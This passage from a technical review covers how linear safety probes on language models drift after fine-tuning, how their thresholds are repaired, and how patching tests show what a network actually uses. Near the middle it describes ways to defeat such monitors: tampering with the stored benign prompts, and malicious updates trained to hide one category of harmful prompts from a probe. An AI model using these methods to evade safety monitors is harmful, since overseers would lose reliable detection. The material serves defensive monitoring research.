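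*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a clearer case of lost information. In one experiment, training pushed a model's activity closer to a reconstruction made from a written description of that activity. Details that the description left out disappeared from the activity, and newly fitted probes couldn't recover them. The model predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed the loss.

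### When the direction has moved

Duan (2026) reports in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that the usual problem after fine-tuning is a change of direction. Duan fitted linear probes to two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes frozen through 12 kinds of model update.

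Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases, and the AUC never dropped below 0.70. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small matrices added to the weights, caused a drop that large in 43 per cent of cases. QLoRA, which does the same to a quantised model, did so in 54 per cent. Both kinds of fine-tuning left about one probe in seven below 0.70. The 2,520 cases share two models and four tasks, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with that many independent cases. However, fine-tuning did more harm than quantisation in both models.

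The probes for personal data were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57 per cent of cases, and the probes for refusal were the least fragile, with a large drop in 8 per cent. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data, which may have changed the directions these probes used. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable after fine-tuning on refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't always make its probe fail.

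When Duan refitted probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. The information had mostly survived. Refitting requires labelled examples for every probe, though, and a map between the models doesn't. Engineers run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fit a map from the new activity h′ to the old activity h:

h ≈ Ah′ + a.

They can then use the old probe, with weights w and constant b, on the mapped activity. Since

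w·(Ah′ + a) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·a + b),

this is the same as giving the probe new weights and a new constant, and one map updates every probe on that layer. The fit needs plenty of prompts. With 4,096 units, A has about 17 million entries and each prompt supplies only 4,096 equations, so engineers with fewer than about 4,100 prompts have to penalise large entries or restrict the map, for example to a rotation or reflection, as Procrustes does.

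In Duan's tests, such a map repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard for a repair was low (regaining half of the lost AUC), but the actual recovery was much better. Probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC, and the map restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the map's flexibility doesn't explain the repair.

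Probes can fail much faster than this. Dingeto found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map like the one above restored full performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone corrected about half of the drift, and correcting the rest required stretching or skewing the activity along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. If a Procrustes map fails to repair a probe, it is worth trying a more flexible map before concluding that the information is gone.

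### When only the threshold is wrong

A model update can make a probe's old threshold unreliable without changing its AUC. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4 per cent. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold flags 6.4 per cent. If the scores of harmful prompts shift and stretch in the same way, every prompt keeps its rank, so the AUC doesn't change.

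Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts across 16 public updates of language models. They set each probe to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, then froze it. In the first phase, which mostly compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second phase, which mostly covered later updates to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The phases also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

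The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, after an update to Mistral-7B that lowered the AUC by only 0.0058. Another Mistral update reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74 to 37 per cent, while the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan's criteria, which use only the AUC, classed none of the 18 probes as stale. Comparing the models' geometry can also miss these changes. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the similarity of the activity, measured by CKA, was at least 0.99 in every layer tested, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

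The mean and standard deviation of the benign scores explained most of these changes in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim registered predictions from a model based on these two numbers before scoring the second phase. The predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90 per cent of all cases, and in 77 per cent of cases where the rate had moved appreciably. The model used scores from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicted, so it explains the change rather than forecasting it. A related check, which needs only a stored set of benign prompts, caught 92 per cent of the damaging changes in the first phase and correctly passed 90 per cent of the others.

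The repair is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. In the first phase, this brought the false-positive rate back to within 2 per cent of its target. Resetting the threshold can't undo a real loss of accuracy. In the worst Mistral case, the reset probe caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts, down from 40 per cent before the update.

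The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts that score higher than all the others, the new threshold falls among their scores. In these tests, the probe then caught fewer than 2 per cent of harmful prompts. Setting the threshold from live traffic carries a similar risk, because a rise in the share of harmful requests raises the threshold.

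Mapping the new activity back to the old doesn't necessarily fix the threshold. Shire and Kim's maps fitted by penalised regression preserved the AUC, but the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. This may be because a regression's predictions vary less than the activity they predict. If the spread of the benign scores shrinks to 90 per cent of its original value, a threshold that used to flag 1 per cent of them flags only 0.5 per cent. With Procrustes maps, which can't shrink the activity, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in only 13 of 27 tests.

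### Checking a probe after an update

These results suggest the following order of work for someone who maintains a probe:

1. Before the update, store the probe, its threshold and two sets of prompts that played no part in fitting it, one labelled and one benign.
2. Run both sets through the updated model, and measure the AUC and the false-positive rate at the old threshold.
3. If the AUC has held but the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold.
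4. If the AUC has fallen, fit a map on other prompts and test the old probe on the mapped activity. Reset the threshold afterwards.
5. If the map doesn't help, refit the probe with as many labelled examples as the original had. If the new probe is also worse, a linear readout can no longer extract all of the information, and a nonlinear one can show whether some of it survives in another form.

The second step is also subject to sampling noise. A threshold set to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts should flag about 10 of 1,000, but any count from 4 to 16 is compatible with no change. With 5,000 prompts, the expected count is 50 and the range is proportionally narrower, at about 36 to 64.

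The labelled set should include every kind of harmful prompt that matters. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt at a time. In three of five attempts on one of the three categories, the probe missed many more prompts of that kind, but neither the overall AUC nor the estimated false-positive rate triggered an alarm. Testing the probe on labelled examples from each category detected all three attempts, though Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks succeed.

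Developers who control the training can also try to keep a variable readable. Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains linear readouts together with the model and adds their errors to the model's loss. In Pythia-160M, new probes could then detect which of 64 chosen words a text contained with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The model's prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which could be chance. With 512 chosen words, a simple version of the method failed. Most of the words were absent from any given text, so the readouts achieved a low error by always predicting "absent", and only new probes revealed that the words had not become readable. Giving the rare positive cases more weight solved the problem.

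## Test whether the network uses what was decoded

A readout can accurately decode information that the rest of the network does not use. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, give an example from vision. The number of spikes and their exact timing may both carry information about a stimulus. An experimenter can decode the timing because the equipment records when the stimulus appeared, but a downstream circuit that lacks this information may be able to use only the number. Panzeri and colleagues therefore reserve the term "neural code" for features that both carry information about the stimulus and are used by the animal to make its choice.

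### Errors that match the animal's errors

The weakest test needs only recordings. Suppose a mouse should turn left after a green light and right after a blue one. A readout of its visual cortex identifies the colour on 80 per cent of trials, and the mouse turns the correct way on 75 per cent. If its choices are unrelated to this activity, it should be correct on about 75 per cent of trials whether the readout is right or wrong. If it is correct on 85 per cent of the trials where the readout is right and 35 per cent of those where it is wrong, the mouse and the readout tend to err on the same trials, as we'd expect if the mouse uses the activity. The analyst has to compare trials with the same stimulus, because a faint light could make both err even if the mouse doesn't use this activity.

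Activity can predict both the stimulus and the choice without helping the animal, as Panzeri and colleagues point out. Suppose a mouse should turn left for green and right for blue. A neuron fires 12 spikes on average for green and 8 for blue, but with either colour, more spikes make a right turn more likely. The mouse then tends to be correct when the colour decoded from the neuron is wrong, so the neuron's information about colour can't be guiding it. In *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) developed a measure of how much of the sensory information in a code contributes to behaviour.

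Errors that match the animal's can also come from neurons that don't affect its percept. Suppose two neurons have unit noise variance and a noise correlation of 0.5, and the animal's percept depends only on the first. The second neuron still has a covariance of 0.5 with the percept. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, show how to use such covariances to estimate how many neurons a percept draws on and over how long, but they assume the brain's readout is linear. Signals may also travel back to the visual cortex after the animal has decided, which would produce the same match.

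### Remove or stimulate neurons

Silencing neurons shows whether behaviour depends on them, but not what they contribute. Panzeri and colleagues distinguish instructive populations, which supply the sensory information, from permissive ones, which affect performance in other ways, such as through attention. Silencing either kind makes the animal worse at the task. If silencing has no effect, the neurons may be irrelevant, or other neurons may carry the same information.

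Stimulation allows a more specific prediction. If two neurons fire 1 and 0.5 extra spikes for each degree of tilt, adding 2 spikes to the first and 1 to the second should make the animal report about 2 degrees more tilt. A change of the same size in another direction of activity space serves as a control. The experimenter should add activity along the coding direction (here, a 2-to-1 ratio) rather than in proportion to the readout's weights, since a neuron may have a large weight only because it cancels noise.

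Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, ran such a test in mice that pushed or pulled a fixed joystick. They imaged the dorsolateral striatum, a deep region involved in movement, and fitted a linear decoder to distinguish pushes from pulls. They chose the neurons with the largest weights to form a "push" group and a "pull" group of equal size, each with 4 to 11 neurons (6.7 on average over 21 sessions). These neurons were also more active during their group's action, so noise cancellation doesn't explain their large weights.

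Later in the same session, the mouse's push or pull triggered a hologram of laser light within about 2 milliseconds. The light stimulated the push group, the pull group or neither, which gave six interleaved conditions. By the end of the 100-millisecond stimulation, force had risen when the group matched the action, but not when it didn't. A general boost to movement would have raised force in both cases. The result held for both main types of striatal neuron, one of which neuroscientists have traditionally thought to suppress movement. Because stimulation always began during an action, the experiment doesn't show that a group could start one.

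Light aimed at one neuron can also activate its neighbours. Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025), in *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*, try to reduce this problem by measuring each neuron's sensitivity to nearby light. In the joystick experiment, such spillover would be more likely to reduce the difference between the groups than to create it. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* warns that the effects of stimulation can fade over trials or reverse when the animal's state changes, which is a good reason to interleave the conditions.

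Experimenters can also check that they produced the intended pattern. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a decoder trained only on responses to striped images. With no image on the screen, the researchers then stimulated V1 neurons tuned to the same orientation, and the decoder could classify the resulting activity. This validates the pattern, but an animal would still have to act on it to show that the network uses it.

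### Let the experimenter set the readout

With a brain–computer interface, the experimenter knows which neurons drive the output. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and the decoder completely defines how their activity moves the cursor. The experimenter therefore knows the null space exactly. An arm, by contrast, also receives commands from unrecorded neurons.

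Sadtler and colleagues (2014) tested which decoders of motor cortex activity monkeys could learn to control. This activity mostly stays within a small subspace of the possible patterns, called the intrinsic manifold. According to *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, the monkeys quickly learned new decoders that relied on patterns inside this subspace. They learned much more slowly, or not at all, when a decoder needed patterns outside it.

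Suppose the firing rates of two neurons always rise and fall together. An animal that controls a cursor with their sum could soon adapt if the experimenter reversed the cursor's movement. If their difference controlled the cursor instead, it would hardly move until the animal learned to change one rate without the other. A direction in neural activity can therefore have a large effect on the output even though the network seldom produces activity along it. The interface also can't show whether the brain uses the same weights to move the arm.

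### Swap activity between two runs

In an artificial network, researchers can set any unit to any value. Activation patching uses values that the network itself produced on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activity of one component, such as a layer.
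2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activity with the saved values.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

Researchers can also patch a single direction d, of length one, and leave the rest of the activity alone:

r_patched = r_base + [(r_source − r_base)·d] d.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions to patch. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of items are alike in being matched or mismatched. A candidate algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then does the same for the right pair, and answers yes if the two results agree. To look for the left result in one layer, researchers proceed as follows:

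1. Choose how many dimensions the variable may occupy, say k.
2. Use an orthogonal matrix to describe the layer's activity on new axes, and reserve k of them for the variable.
3. Take a base input and a source input. Replace the base's k values with the source's, convert back to the original units, and let the network finish.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and adjust the matrix so that the network's answer agrees. The network's own weights stay fixed.
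5. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, then test the matrix on pairs left out of the fitting.

In the base AABC, the left pair matches and the right doesn't, so the answer is no. In the source DEFF, the left pair doesn't match. Swapping that left-pair result into the base makes both pairs count as mismatched, so the network should answer yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, cite scores of around 85 per cent from their earlier study of the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task.

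### A patch that opens a silent path

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can change the output in the predicted way even though the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. Suppose activity along direction v follows the variable but has no effect on the output, while activity along direction u would affect the output but is always zero. Let the output be 2u. The source has v = 1 and u = 0, and the base has v = 0 and u = 0.

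Next, we patch the direction halfway between u and v, (u + v)/√2. The source's projection onto it is 1/√2, so the patch adds (1/√2)(u + v)/√2, which sets u and v to 0.5 each and raises the output from 0 to 1. Patching v alone, u alone or both in full leaves the output at 0. The mixed direction picks up information from v and changes the output through u, so the patch creates a path that the network wasn't using.

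The researchers found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model's attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal in a feedforward layer, which had seemed unimportant for the task in the earlier work, and another in the residual stream. They then patched in the signal for the opposite position to make the model output "John".

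| Activity patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Patches after which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

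The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A loss of 46.7 per cent on the logarithmic scale used here would reduce this to about 6 to 1, and a loss above 100 per cent would make it favour the wrong name. In the feedforward layer, most of the effect depended on the inert part, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, although its "inert part" is only the part that three important attention heads can't read.

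A feedforward layer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2, the layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's normal activity usually varies partly along inert directions, so a direction the network uses may also have an inert part. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' toy network, whose three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. Wu and colleagues split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they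 patched only the effective part from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the third unit, even though it carries x to the output.

This calculation leaves the effective part with a length of 0.45, but the patching formula needs a length of one. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the arithmetic shows that it weakens it. The illusory direction also passes, because in a network with one output the effective part of every direction lies on the same line. This means the toy network is too small to be used to judge the test.

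Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are better. When they ran DAS themselves, it reached an interchange accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feedforward layer, and they regard the second result as a failure to find anything. They also note that a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent counts as a 50 per cent loss of preference, though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this strength could change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting. The experiment on names avoided this problem by testing on new names, places and sentence templates.

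Wu and colleagues would describe these directions as discoveries about distributed representations, but that is hard to accept for a layer with random weights, where training can't have put anything there to discover. Whatever we call these directions, a successful patch is weak evidence if it stops working when its inert part is removed, or if patching the whole component has no effect.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

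DAS normally requires the map from activity to variables to be an orthogonal matrix. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activity vector in each layer, and that for every output, each layer has some activity vector that would produce it. The inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network must have enough units to match the algorithm's steps.

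A sufficiently flexible map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs from the activity they produce, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and outputs an activity vector that makes the network produce that answer. The map does the computation instead of the network, as a powerful probe can on the control tasks.

The experiments came close to this extreme. Sutter and colleagues replaced the orthogonal matrix with an invertible neural network and tested Pythia models on the task with the two names. They reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

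That difference is the best argument for restricting the map, because a score that is high before the network has learned anything isn't evidence of what it learned. But a restricted map may miss variables that the network does encode. On the task with two pairs, linear maps failed to find the variables in the third layer of a small network, while nonlinear maps found them in every layer. The network may have encoded them nonlinearly there, or the nonlinear map may have computed them itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map and an accurate one.

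The theorem also doesn't establish whether researchers can learn such a map from limited data. For one algorithm, which copied the first item, even the nonlinear map scored about 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small. Testing on new kinds of input and running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would help, since even linear maps sometimes score above chance on untrained networks. A high score doesn't rule out other algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers had previously proposed a few candidates by hand from a vast space of possible algorithms.

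### Repeat the test when the units change

An intervention shows what the network used on the day of the test. Suppose that on Monday a network encodes a variable along the direction (1, 0), and the next stage reads it with the weights (1, 0). By Friday both have changed to (0, 1). Adding activity along Monday's direction now has no effect, although the network still uses the variable as before. The readout weights can also change while every tuning curve stays the same. If they go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), one extra spike in the first neuron changes the output by 0.9 instead of 0.5.

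Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing and stimulating their groups within one session. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a study of a man who learned to type with a brain–computer interface, recalibrated the decoder every day to compensate for changes in neural activity. In OpenCoder, removing a construct's old carriers had no clearly greater effect than removing random units.

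Refitting the weights may not be enough if the decoder's input is still projected onto an old subspace. In simulations reported in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, freezing the estimate of the subspace reduced performance even though the decoder could still adapt. Researchers should therefore re-identify the units, direction or subspace from current data before repeating an intervention. Testing both the old and new directions shows whether the variable has moved. If the intervention works only along the new direction, the network still uses the variable but now represents it along a different direction.

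Each date also needs its own random controls, with the same number of units, similar activity and an equally large change. Matching the size of the change is very important for a patch, because a random direction among 768 dimensions captures very little of the difference between two activity vectors. Without adjustment, a random patch would hardly change anything, and almost any fitted direction would look special by comparison.

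Without controls on both dates, a network that has become more fragile can look like one that still uses the variable. If removing the current carriers adds 12 percentage points of error on Monday and 9 on Friday, the network seems to depend on them almost as much as before. But if removing random units adds 2 points on Monday and 7 on Friday, the effect specific to the carriers has fallen from 10 points to 2, and most of the error added on Friday comes from the network's general fragility.
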